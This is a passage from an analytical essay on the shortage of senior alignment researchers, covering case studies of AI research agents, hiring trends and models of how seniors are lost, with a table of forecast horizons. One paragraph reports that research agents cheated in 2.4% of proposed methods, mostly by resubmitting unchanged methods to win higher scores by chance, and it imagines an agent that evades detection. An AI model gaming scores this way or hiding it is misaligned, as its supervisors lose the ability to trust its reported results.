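Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the case studies, knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the main organisers were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself rapidly, and disclosed this. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, but the organisers had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The case studies are good evidence about the agents available in mid-2026 but much weaker evidence about agents in 2028.

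Together, the two studies suggest that current systems can replace some of what a departing researcher produced if somebody has specified a measurable goal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks have no such goal and are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. A laboratory might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. This is a reason to have more experienced people check the work, but a limited one, because they could miss these errors too.

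Cheating by research agents adds to the work of checking their results. Chen and colleagues found it in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have taken up a lot of a supervisor's time.

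### AI systems as supervisors

The shortage would also ease if AI systems, like research managers, could take over part of the supervision. Juniors already take some of their questions to AI systems. In a staff study on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, engineers said they now ask Claude first when they have questions they used to ask colleagues. Some reported fewer chances to mentor, and one said junior people came to them with questions less often.

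If those were mainly questions about code, seniors gain time and little is lost. But a junior who asks a colleague about a bug may also hear that the whole experiment is a bad idea, and a tool that answers only the question it is asked is unlikely to point that out. The staff study doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

In the case studies, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later found. However, the reviewers listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. A junior researcher with some judgement could get more out of such reviews than the agents did, but much of what a junior needs from a senior is help telling which criticisms matter.

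### Fewer junior posts now, fewer seniors later

Because of automation, the employers MATS interviewed in 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can direct AI systems. They also valued taste and judgement more. If they are right, each senior researcher will be worth more, and so will each mid-career researcher about to become one.

There is some evidence of this shift elsewhere. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and treated firms as adopters of generative AI if they had advertised for people to integrate it. According to a summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), junior employment at the adopters fell sharply relative to other firms from early 2023. The adopters may have differed in other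 ways that affected junior hiring, and this kind of comparison can only partly rule that out.

In the survey in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 63% of managers expected AI to have no effect on their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 31% expected that hiring to fall, and 5.5% expected it to rise. None of these sources covers alignment teams specifically, where the lack of supervisors already limits junior hiring.

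The damage from fewer junior posts takes years to appear. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models the stock of seniors much as the worked example does. When junior hiring falls, the senior stock stays on its old path until the smaller intake reaches seniority, then declines to a permanently lower level. Suppose that becoming senior takes seven years, a tenth of seniors leave each year, and a field of constant size cuts junior hiring by a third. The field would have as many seniors as before for seven years, 17% fewer after fourteen and eventually a third fewer. An employer who judged the cut after five years would see the savings but no loss of seniors. The paper presents this as an accounting result that follows from a fall in hiring, not as evidence that AI causes one.

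*The Capability Transfer* (2026) simulates a similar process for firms in general. In its main version, junior headcount reaches its lowest point in 2027, and in 2032 the number of seniors falls below what firms need. The results depend heavily on the settings. Junior headcount falls by 30% in one version and by only 8% in another, so the order of events deserves more confidence than the dates.

Juniors can also lose training without losing jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and later become about as skilled as that expert. When machines take over some entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer novices for the same work. The displaced novices move to weaker experts and learn less. Output rises immediately, but the best methods then spread more slowly,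 even if the total number of junior jobs stays the same. They spread faster if automation saves so much supervision time that the best experts take on more projects and more novices overall.

In Ide's model, novices can pay for a place with a top expert only by working for less, and automation reduces the value of that work. Something similar could happen in alignment, where a well-known researcher who can hand experiments to agents has less reason to accept a fellow, even one whose stipend someone else pays. Funders could respond by paying the mentor's employer for the hours spent supervising. That wouldn't give seniors more time, but it might persuade them to spend more of it on juniors.

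### If time is short

Someone who leaves at the start of mid-career would have become senior five years later if they had stayed, and the first newcomer they took on would have become senior seven years after that. How much of the loss matters therefore depends on how far ahead one looks. The table uses the worked example's 10% yearly exit rate throughout and assumes that each senior takes on one newcomer a year.

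| Horizon | Years of the person's own work lost | Newcomers they would have started | Seniors missing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 years | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 15 years | 7.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Over five years, the field loses the person's own work and a chance that they would have produced one more senior at the end of that period. The number of missing seniors drops from year 5 to year 10 because the person might have left by then anyway. By year 15, the person who left accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.2 missing seniors, and the rest are people they would have trained.

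Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to put the field on either horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives one of the faster forecasts, in which AI systems could, as early as 2027, do tasks that take a person weeks if the current trend holds. Kirgis and colleagues point out that part of its evidence is Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. Their own agents failed at weeks-long research. On Anthropic's forecast, a newcomer who starts in late 2026 would become senior in 2033, probably too late to matter. Funders would do better to keep existing seniors and people in the last year or two of mid-career, and to hire outsiders who can direct work almost immediately. Keeping someone who has just started mid-career would help only through that person's own work, some of which agents might soon do.

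Several organisers of the case studies think AI systems are unlikely to start improving themselves at a runaway pace soon. They give no date, but the simulation in *The Capability Transfer* describes a world with this slower progress, in which firms still need human seniors in 2032 and run short of them. In that case, preventing exits at the start of mid-career would bring benefits over fifteen years, and so would keeping junior posts open after agents can do much of the junior work.

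Someone one year away from being able to lead is worth keeping whether progress is fast or slow. Deciding whether to keep training newcomers is harder. If the field stops training them and progress turns out to be slow, it may not notice the mistake until about 2033, and would then need another seven years to correct it. If it keeps training them and progress is fast, seniors will have spent some of their time on people who never become senior, during the only years when that time could have made a difference.
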